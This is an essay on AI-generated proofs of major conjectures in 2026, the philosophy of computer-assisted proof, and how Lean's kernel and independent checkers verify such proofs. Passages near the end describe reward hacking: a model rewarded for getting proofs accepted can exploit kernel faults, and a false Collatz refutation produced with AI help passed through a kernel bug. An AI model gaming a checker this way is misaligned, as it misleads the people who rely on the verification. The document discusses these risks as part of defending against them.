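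Some evidence suggests that AI's mathematical writing has improved quickly. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten research problems to test AI systems, in a project called First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt examined the solutions and found that many correct ones were so badly written that it was hard to identify the main ideas. Tao reports that in a second round, which used models available in late May, expert referees judged exposition as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. So the poor exposition of early machine proofs is not a good reason to expect later ones to be just as hard to follow.

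### After the proofs appeared

People began to understand some of the 2026 results within days, most easily the Jacobian counterexample. Tao starts his post about it by noting that a map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant can be undone near each point, so the counterexample shows only that a polynomial map like this can't always be undone everywhere. His reconstruction of the map came two days after the announcement, so a person supplied much of the explanation for the machine's answer.

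In October, researchers similarly posted simpler proofs within days after OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis was a widely used assumption in computer science that every method for solving a certain kind of logic problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. The simpler proofs illustrate Tao's remark that the first proof of a result is often not the right one.

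The Riemann proof is much harder to digest. Alpöge himself said when he released it that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. But by the end of that day, an outline was already available on the website of Bartosz Naskręcki. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and summarizes it in three steps:

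1. A long argument in number theory shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers, and that there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, one of these sums would have to break the limit. So there are no such zeros.
3. Apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, the zeros lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is ½. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left of it either.

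A mathematician can follow steps 2 and 3 without much trouble, since they use familiar reasoning. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. The outline lists the tools used there, but someone could read the list and still not understand why the limit holds.

Rubinstein tried to fill in more of the detail, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November he had a 265-page guide to the proof for the original Riemann hypothesis, with one simple case of the construction worked out in full. But the guide relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, which contain most of the difficulty of step 1. Another attempt, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, maps every file of the original proof and uses an automatic classifier to assign each one to an area of mathematics. The classifier's labels match a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time, so the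 map is rough at best.

The biggest change came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long. Cutts estimated that the original would take 13 working years to read. At the same speed, a person could read the new version in about three weeks, which makes it hard to maintain that the proof is too long for people. Someone may have read it by the new year.

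But a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition that is at least four times as long as the compact one. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted about 478,000 lines in the readable edition. People who judged progress only by line count would prefer the compact edition, which is the sort of mistake Goodhart's law describes.

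Over the following two days, contributors made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but it stayed about the same length, and the number of definitions and theorems that the final result depends on fell by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, followed these changes and concluded that the effort was stuck and needed a bigger idea, and that this was "still not the proof I would find elegant". Two days is too short to show that progress has stopped, and Dehaye had been working on a rival version. But it is plausible that removing unnecessary steps is easier for AI than finding the concept that would make most of the steps unnecessary.

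Weatherall and Wolfson would not be surprised that people are learning from machine-made proofs. They accept that such a proof can stimulate a mathematician who reads it, but say that the contribution to mathematics is what the mathematician then produces, and that the text itself is "essentially sterile". This doesn't seem to be a special problem for machines, since a book by a mathematician who died a century ago also contributes nothing to anyone's understanding until somebody reads it. If number theorists came to understand step 1 from a model's explanation, they would still have what Thurston wanted.

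A better worry is about which theorems machines will choose to prove. Weatherall and Wolfson point out that mathematicians' interests change as they understand more, and doubt that a system trained on past mathematics could reproduce this change. This worry hardly applies to the three famous conjectures, which people chose long ago, but it will matter more if AI systems begin to set most of the problems too.

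### How far the four results have come

On this view, the unit distance disproof is the most successful of the four. Experts have checked it, rewritten it and learned something from it, so it has reached Tao's fourth stage. The disproof is also hard to reconcile with Rav's claim that automated theorem provers can't have new ideas, because the model was the first to use those number systems on this problem.

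The Jacobian counterexample is a proof even by De Toffoli and Duede's standard, which is that people can share a proof and check it for themselves. It gave people very little insight at first, and most of its value will probably come from attempts to explain it, as happened with the space that refuted Poincaré's claim.

Supporters of this view disagree most about the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede call it an empty triumph, while Hadari and Koberda can say that it gave mathematicians knowledge immediately and that understanding has begun to follow. The second description fits events since November better. The proof has passed Tao's second stage and is partway through the third, with AI systems doing much of the writing. Nobody has yet published a full explanation of why step 1 works. Until somebody does, people have most of the benefits of knowing the theorem but few of those they expected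 from proving it.

The unread manuscripts are still at the first stage. Even if every theorem in them is true, they contribute almost nothing until somebody reads them. Unlike a formalist, someone who holds this view can hope to learn from the faulty manuscripts too. A wrong sign is unlikely to teach anybody much, but a careful reader might find a mistake as fruitful as Poincaré's.

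## Must a person be able to follow a proof for anyone to know the theorem?

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. It is less clear whether anyone can know it if nobody can follow the proof. Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when a computer did part of the proof of the four colour theorem. The people who used that computer understood exactly what it was doing, but nobody can trace how a language model arrives at a proof.

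### What the computer did in 1976

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kempe's failed proof of 1879 contained the strategy that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken later used to prove it at the University of Illinois. The strategy starts by supposing some maps need five colours and taking one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries.

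Suppose this smallest map contains a country with only three neighbours. If we merge that country into one of its neighbours, the new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so the fourth is free, and the original map didn't need five colours after all. The smallest map therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

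Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, but his argument for the case of exactly five was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of larger arrangements. They had to show that every map they needed to consider contains at least one arrangement on the list, and that every arrangement on the list is reducible, meaning that it can't appear in the smallest map needing five colours. Such a map would have to contain one of these arrangements, so it can't exist.

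Appel and Haken showed that the list was complete by analysing about 10,000 cases by hand, and used computers to show that the arrangements were reducible. Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* gives a small example of a reducibility check, for a diamond of four five-sided countries surrounded by a ring of six others. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond at once, and the other 15 do so after some swaps of colours elsewhere in the map. A person can check this example, but a ring of 14 countries, the largest size in the proof, has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder arrangements would take a person about five years of full-time work. They used 1,200 hours on three computers, and the published proof relied on 1,482 arrangements.

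The referees checked the computer part of the four color theorem's proof by running an independent program. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the computer's role, but most of the known mistakes were in the part done by people. Laurel Appel, who helped check the 700 pages of detailed working, found about 800 errors, nearly all of them minor. In the 1990s four mathematicians tried to verify the whole proof and gave up after a week, mainly because of the part done by hand. They instead produced their own proof, which had 633 arrangements and used a computer for both parts. Nobody has yet found a proof that people can check unaided, and *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) still needs a computer for its cases.

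### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof had changed what mathematical knowledge is. The argument, which Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct in more detail, goes roughly like this:

1. A proof in the traditional sense convinces mathematicians, has a formal version, and is surveyable.
2. The proof of the four colour theorem is convincing and has a formal version, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check all the calculations in a lifetime.
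3. Mathematicians fill this gap by running a computer, and they trust the computer because of evidence that such machines are reliable.
4. So either the theorem has no proof, or the word "proof" has changed its meaning and we know the theorem partly by experiment.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem. He concluded that it was the first mathematical statement people knew a posteriori, meaning that their justification relied on observation.

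The argument uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the proof as a whole. Nobody can check every step of Appel and Haken's proof by hand, but anyone who follows the argument about the smallest map can see why the steps, if correct, prove the theorem. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, people could at first do neither, so it was a harder case than the one Tymoczko had in mind.

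According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026), Wittgenstein instead connected surveyability with whether people can reproduce a proof and recognize the result as the same proof. Anyone can copy a Lean file perfectly, but if it had 17 million lines, they would need a computer to check that the copy matched the original.

### Is surveying part of a proof?

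Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the process of checking it, since surveying is how we find out whether something is a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that you can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller thought the same was true of a proof that no mathematician can follow.

This seems right about what a proof is, and a formalist would agree. But it doesn't answer Tymoczko's claim about how we *know* the theorem. If we can check a proof only by running a machine and observing the result, our knowledge that the proof is correct may still rest on an experiment.

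In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that this was anything new. When you multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, you rely on having copied the figures correctly and stayed focused, so your reasons for trusting the answer are partly facts about you. Many ordinary proofs contain calculations, so by Tymoczko's reasoning people knew plenty of theorems partly by experiment long before computers.

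Detlefsen and Luker accepted that conclusion. But if it is absurd to say that people know ordinary theorems by experiment, then perhaps relying on a calculation, by a person or a machine, doesn't make knowledge empirical.

### Memory, testimony and machines

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge defended this second conclusion with a comparison to memory. Suppose that on page 40 of a proof you use a lemma you proved on page 3. You remember proving it, and you infer the next step from the lemma itself, without testing your memory or adding "my memory is usually reliable" as a premise. Burge thought you can therefore know the theorem a priori, although you would lose your right to believe it if you learned your memory was failing.

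Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain how Burge extended this to computers. Memory is a "rational resource", meaning that it helps people reason. A thermometer isn't, because it supplies information that people couldn't get by reasoning. Appel and Haken's computer was more like memory, since it did the reasoning they would have done, only faster. They were therefore entitled to believe its results unless they had reason to think it was malfunctioning.

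The comparison has a weakness. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's description of memory in deductive reasoning as "purely preservative", meaning that it keeps a belief available with whatever justification the belief already had. You once went through the proof of your lemma, but nobody went through the reductions of all 1,482 arrangements, so the computer had no earlier justification to preserve. Burge could answer that the computer produced the justification by doing the reasoning. He would then have to say that reasoning can justify a belief even if it never took place in anyone's mind.

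People can also reasonably rely on their memories without testing them first, but they do test programs. Gonthier, who produced a fully machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem in 2004, notes that people can validate a proof-checking program empirically, because it runs on many inputs. Duede and Davey accept that tests are necessary, but in their view the tests show that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and after that our belief rests on the reasoning alone. The tests and the reasoning are hard to separate so neatly, because Appel and Haken would have had little right to believe what their program printed if nobody had tested it.

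Burge later gave up part of the position, the claim that people can sometimes know things purely a priori from what others tell them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to see this as a large mistake, because a hearer has to perceive the speaker's words, which makes the knowledge at least slightly empirical. His retraction was about testimony, but the same reasoning seems to apply to someone reading a computer's output.

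So Tymoczko was probably right that knowledge of the four colour theorem is partly empirical. This matters less than it seems, because empirical knowledge can be very secure. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed that people know such theorems only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Tymoczko and Burge agreed that people know the four colour theorem, and disagreed only about what kind of knowledge it is.

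### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey ask whether Burge's defence also covers AI. They call a program mathematically transparent if people understand both its method and how its code carries out that method. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which arrangement their computer was examining and what it was doing with it. (Duede and Davey describe the program as checking that 1,834 graphs were four-colourable, which doesn't match Appel and Haken's own account, but their argument doesn't depend on this detail.)

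A trained neural network is not transparent in this way. Duede and Davey imagine training one to identify four-colourable graphs. It makes no mistakes on a set of new graphs, so a mathematician gives it the list of graphs on which the theorem depends, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. The mathematician knows how the network learned but not how it reaches its classifications, and so can't treat it as carrying out the mathematician's own reasoning. Its record is good inductive evidence for the theorem, just as a thermometer's past accuracy is good evidence that its next reading is correct, but Duede and Davey deny that this gives a priori knowledge. They say the same of language models, even though these write out their arguments in readable prose.

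A person can avoid this problem by checking the model's output, if it is short enough. In 2023 researchers used a language model to find 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, in a generalized sense of "line". The previous record was 496. People could verify the answer, so it didn't matter that they couldn't explain how the model had found it. The Jacobian counterexample is similar.

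For proofs that are too long for people to follow, Duede and Davey suggest having the model write a formal proof and running a transparent checker on it. The checker goes through the proof as a person would, so we could say at some point that it is checking inference 15,435 and confirming that B follows from A and "if A, then B". If it finds no errors, we know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true, even if we still don't understand how the model works.

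This describes the Riemann proof well. Nobody can explain why Claude wrote the lines it did, but Lean's kernel checks them using published rules. By Duede and Davey's argument, people could know the Riemann hypothesis was true as soon as the check finished, even though nobody had followed the proof. This is compatible with Duede's later view that the same proof is an empty triumph. De Toffoli and Duede use "proof" to mean something people can grasp, and a person might know a theorem without having a proof in that sense.

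Duede and Davey require the checker to work exactly as a person would, which seems too strict. If a checker used a shortcut that no person would use, but somebody had proved in a page that the shortcut never accepts a bad step, we would have no less reason to trust the checker. The condition should instead be that people understand why the checker accepts only correct steps. Very few mathematicians have studied Lean's kernel closely enough to understand this for themselves. The rest depend on those who have, so at best they know the hypothesis from other people's reports.

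Nobody had run a checker on the unread manuscripts. Until somebody checks them, Duede and Davey would allow only inductive grounds for believing the results. Yet specialists could follow these manuscripts, which are in ordinary prose, while the original Riemann proof was far too long for anyone to read before its certification. If knowledge depended on surveyability, the manuscripts would be in the better position. Whether someone or something trustworthy has checked a proof seems to matter more than whether a person could check it.

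### How 91 can pass for a prime

Inductive evidence can be extremely strong. For example, a number that isn't prime passes k random rounds of the Miller–Rabin test for primes with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since the 1990s that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such probabilistic proofs.

Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that probabilistic proofs lack a property he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if experts can become convinced of the theorem just by going through the proof, without trusting its author. The Miller–Rabin test fails this requirement, and a small example shows why.

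The number 91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime. In one round of the test, you choose a random number a from 1 to 90 and divide a⁴⁵ by 91. (The exponent is half of 90.) If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90.

- If a is 2, the remainder is 57, which shows that 91 is not prime.
- If a is 10, start with 10³ = 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 90. That is one less than 91, so it behaves like −1. Since 10⁴⁵ is 10³ multiplied by itself until there are 15 factors, it behaves like (−1)¹⁵, which is −1. The remainder is therefore 90, and 91 passes.

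Of the 90 possible choices, 18 let 91 pass. A random round therefore gives the wrong answer one time in five, which is within the test's limit of one in four.

Now suppose that an author reports that 91 passed five rounds, with 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. The report is correct, and readers can confirm each calculation. If the author chose the five numbers at random, a number that isn't prime would pass all five rounds with probability at most 4⁻⁵, or about one in a thousand. But the author could have picked these five knowing that 91 would pass with them. The report would be the same either way, so readers have to trust the author about how the numbers were chosen. With an ordinary proof, readers can check whether the steps follow, however the author found them.

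This explains well why mathematicians don't publish such tests as proofs, but it is a weaker reason to deny that anyone can *know* a number is prime by testing it. If you run 50 rounds yourself with a good source of random numbers, you don't have to trust an author, and Fallis can fairly ask what more you need. Other people can run their own rounds too, although they would then be relying on new evidence instead of your record.

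Transferability helps to explain why a checked proof is better than a model's good record. Anyone can run a checker on the Riemann proof, and it makes no difference if Claude produced a thousand failed attempts first. If OpenAI reported that 95 per cent of a sample of its manuscripts were correct, readers would need to know how it had chosen the sample. Tanswell and Berg also wanted to distinguish proof from mere reliability, but they relied on the idea that a model's concepts might be alien to ours, which Easwaran's distinction doesn't need to assume.

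### Who knows the theorem?

Sometimes no individual has checked a whole proof. When Appel and Haken submitted theirs, Jean Mayer refereed the part they had done by hand and Frank Allaire the part done by computer. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar case in 1985, a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the result alone. Hardwig thought it would be absurd to say that nobody knew the result, since so much of science depends on such work. Either a person can know something by trusting others who have the evidence, or it is the group that knows it.

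Trusting others is normal in mathematics. Burge argued that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. He reasoned that speech is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources can generally be relied on to present the truth. This argument gives less support to trusting what a language model writes, because a model can write fluently even when its reasoning is unsound.

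Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of the new proof are trusting other people, including Lean's maintainers. This is ordinary testimony, except that the maintainers had not followed the proof either. They were reporting a program's result, much as a doctor reports a laboratory's. If the doctor can know from the laboratory that you have an infection, and you can know it from the doctor, it is hard to see why mathematicians couldn't know in the same way that the hypothesis is true.

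It is harder to say that mathematicians knew the Riemann hypothesis as a group on the grounds that each had followed part of the proof. Mayer and Allaire had checked both parts of the four colour proof between them, but in November 2026 mathematicians' combined understanding of the Riemann proof would still have left out most of it. Twenty people could split the shorter version into shares of 3,800 lines, each of which would take about a day to read at the speed Cutts assumed. But none of them would have an overall view of the argument, and their check would probably be less reliable than Lean's. It would give the group some independent evidence that the proof was right, but it isn't clear that the group would then know the theorem.

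The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in 2010 that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Bird imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a refereed journal. Everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it, and years later another researcher finds it through an index and uses the result. In Bird's view, the scientific community knew the result all along, because it was available to anyone who needed it.

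OpenAI's unread manuscripts are also available, and a mathematician who searches them might find exactly the lemma they need, but they would have to check its proof before using it. Bird's researcher can use the forgotten result straight away because referees approved the paper before everyone forgot it. *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* (Pantsar, 2024) argues that mathematicians should assess machine-made proofs in essentially the same way as human ones, and mathematicians don't normally count an unrefereed manuscript as established just because it is online.

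## What a computer check of a proof establishes

People can mean several things when they say that Lean has checked a proof. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing them, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean processes all of it without errors?
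3. Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the kernel?

We can answer the last three questions by running programs, provided the programs work. Somebody has to answer the first by reading the statement and deciding whether it matches what mathematicians mean.

### Is it the right statement?

Buzzard illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. His faulty Lean version compiles, but it allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

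Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A similar mistake in an open conjecture could be more misleading, because an AI system might refute the faulty version and report that the conjecture was false. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) warned of this in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* after nearly misstating the Riemann hypothesis themselves.

The zeta function has no value at 1, where its sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and grows without limit. Giving every function a value everywhere is convenient in Lean, so 1/0 is 0 by convention. Loeffler and Stoll's definition of the zeta function contains the term 1/(1 − s), so the convention gives their function a value at 1 that nobody deliberately chose. Loeffler first stated the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every zero has real part ½ unless it is a negative even number. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that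 if the accidental value at 1 were 0, then 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and Loeffler's statement would be trivially false.

A delicate calculation showed that the value is ½(γ − ln 4π), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. That comes to about −0.98, so the first version had been correct by luck. Mathlib's statement now has an extra condition, s ≠ 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives a Lean proof that the statements with and without this condition are equivalent. The condition is still useful because it lets readers see that the statement is right without doing the calculation.

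Two identically worded statements can mean different things, because the names in them are defined elsewhere. The original Riemann proof and the shorter version that followed five days later use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the top-level definitions were the same in both but some underlying ones differed, and that he had not formally checked whether the two versions are equivalent.

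Some statements take far more code. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

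This is better evidence than it sounds. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. But a successful proof wouldn't expose a mistake that made the list too long. In the extreme case, a list defined to include every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial.

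In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume it does.

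Small projects have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the website's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

### The checks on the Riemann proof

Just compiling a very long proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

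Code can also compile and prove the wrong thing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that users can name any statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the whole numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A program called Comparator guards against such tricks. Somebody first writes a short file containing only the statement, using trusted definitions. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. Its guarantee depends on conditions listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index, including that the kernel is correct.

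Sutherland published the results of many checks on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The 8,322 Mathlib files that the proof used were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered a definition.
- The Riemann hypothesis and the four related theorems in the release depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's own kernel accepted every file again in a separate run.
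- An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three.
- A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five of them needed a higher limit on the number of steps.

Nanoda and con-leche worked from an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains definitions and proofs but can't run code, so malicious instructions hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered with either program. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, Comparator and con-leche had both confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

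Some of these checkers are more independent than others. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented lean4lean as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. But it closely follows the official kernel in how it treats some definitions, so the two can share mistakes. Agreement between Nanoda and the official kernel is stronger evidence, because Chris Bailey wrote Nanoda separately in another programming language.

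### What Lean assumes

A Lean proof can use axioms of its author's choosing, including false ones, so checkers ask Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem. The three standard ones are:

- Propositional extensionality: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- Quotient soundness: if one groups things together by some relation, related things become equal. For example, if one groups whole numbers by their remainder on division by 12, then 1 and 13 become the same object.
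- Choice: there is a way to pick an object from any type that has one.

The list shows which axioms a particular proof uses, and another proof of the same theorem may need fewer. The list can change even if the proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line proof about even numbers that uses two of the axioms in one release of Lean and all three in the next, because the newer release fills in a routine step differently. So an intuitionist who objects to choice can't tell from the list alone whether a theorem needs it.

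Lean's basic rules are much stronger than these three axioms suggest. They belong to type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that type theory makes Russell's paradoxical set a syntax error. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, and each new level adds roughly as much strength as one more inaccessible cardinal adds to ordinary set theory, ZFC. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many of these cardinals is consistent.

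Bresolin and Mamino explain why this isn't enough. They imagine a mathematician who accepts that set theory and receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Hilbert's argument from consistency works for the Riemann hypothesis but not for this conjecture, because no finite calculation could refute it. Knowing that Lean is consistent if and only if the set theory is doesn't help either, because even a consistent system can prove some false statements about numbers.

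Bresolin and Mamino's theorem that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers fills this gap. If Lean proves the twin prime conjecture, so does the set theory, and the mathematician should believe it. They have formalized in Lean only the half that turns set-theoretic proofs into Lean proofs. The half this mathematician needs, which turns Lean proofs into set-theoretic ones, has only an informal proof on paper.

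### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

A good logic is no help if the kernel applies it wrongly. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Ramana Kumar had produced the refutation with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Lean's creator explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define data types whose members contain other members of the same type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For some of these definitions, the kernel lost part of the information before checking it. An author could put a meaningless expression in the unchecked part and use it to derive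 a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the supposed refutation gave no information about Collatz's procedure.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

Kumar's code had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the part that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated fault that Bailey's project had already fixed in newer versions. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the fault.

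Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew harsher conclusions in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He compared relying on a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specializing in cybersecurity had helped find several more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Those faults were found in a deliberate search, not in an attempt to prove a theorem, but they show that a second checker can help.

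Paulson's other criticism is harder to answer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, whereas systems such as Isabelle construct them outside the kernel from a few simpler principles. In those systems, a mistake in a construction can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify its logic and write smaller kernels.

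Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), Ilunga exploited a fault in how Lean extracts part of a text to make Lean display marks of approval beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault affected Lean 4.33.1, the release that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Compiling that proof without errors was therefore weaker evidence than nanoda's acceptance of it, because nanoda doesn't run on Lean's software.

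### Checkers with proofs of their own

By this time, AI had become good both at finding faults and at writing proofs too long for people to inspect. In slides about Lean, de Moura quotes Tao's warning that a proof assistant must have no backdoors, because "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success, so if a model is rewarded only for getting proofs accepted, exploiting a fault can earn it as much reward as doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (December 2026) reported not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

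Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. In July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran, but it was too slow for practical use. Their next attempt led to con-leche. Claude wrote the program and a proof about it under Breitner's close supervision.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that Lean's types can be interpreted as sets so that all the accepted theorems are true. No model makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept one if the set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean can't prove the consistency of its own logic unless that logic is inconsistent, so a proof in Lean that con-leche is safe needs an extra assumption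 such as this one.

This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a fault in that kernel might have let a bad proof through. But for a false Riemann proof to pass all the checks, con-leche would also need a fault that the false proof could exploit, and nanoda would have to make a mistake at the right place too. Claude helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, which may seem worrying, but Bailey's checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

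Con-leche could still give a wrong answer if the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program, is faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to make the same mistake. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof, although Sutherland first had to replace an older copy of con-leche that didn't support one kind of definition used in the proof.

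### A valid proof beside a faulty one

Checking a Lean proof does not check the prose argument that often accompanies it, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. In one example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, so Lean verified the theorem without checking the flawed argument.

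They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI had published a prose proof and a Lean proof that a fluid's motion can "blow up". One lemma in the prose bounds the size of a solution and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on). The bound uses m + 4 derivatives of the function that determines the solution, but the corresponding result in Lean uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effects of pressure by a different argument.

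Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the prose proof is wrong. The mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with four extra derivatives, because nothing in the Lean code supports that version. Someone who only wants to know whether the fluid can blow up can ignore them.

The polynomial example also bears on Avigad's view that formalizing a correct informal proof may include correcting errors. That seems a fair description of how people formalize proofs. But if the person or model formalizing the proof may correct errors, success doesn't show that the original had none. Somebody has to compare the two arguments to find out.

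Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could do this reliably for every text. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop, which no algorithm can do. The result covers all possible texts, including contrived ones, so it doesn't show that AI will translate ordinary papers badly. Their examples are better evidence that current models sometimes translate badly.

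The Riemann proof avoided the problem at first because Alpöge published no prose for it to match. People and AI systems have since written guides to the proof, but Lean's check of the 17 million lines does not show that these guides describe the proof correctly.

### Meaning, consistency and machines

So many checks leave very little doubt that the steps of the Riemann proof follow Lean's rules. People who believe the theorem on this basis still have to trust that its statement means what they think, that Lean's logic is consistent, and that the computers worked properly.

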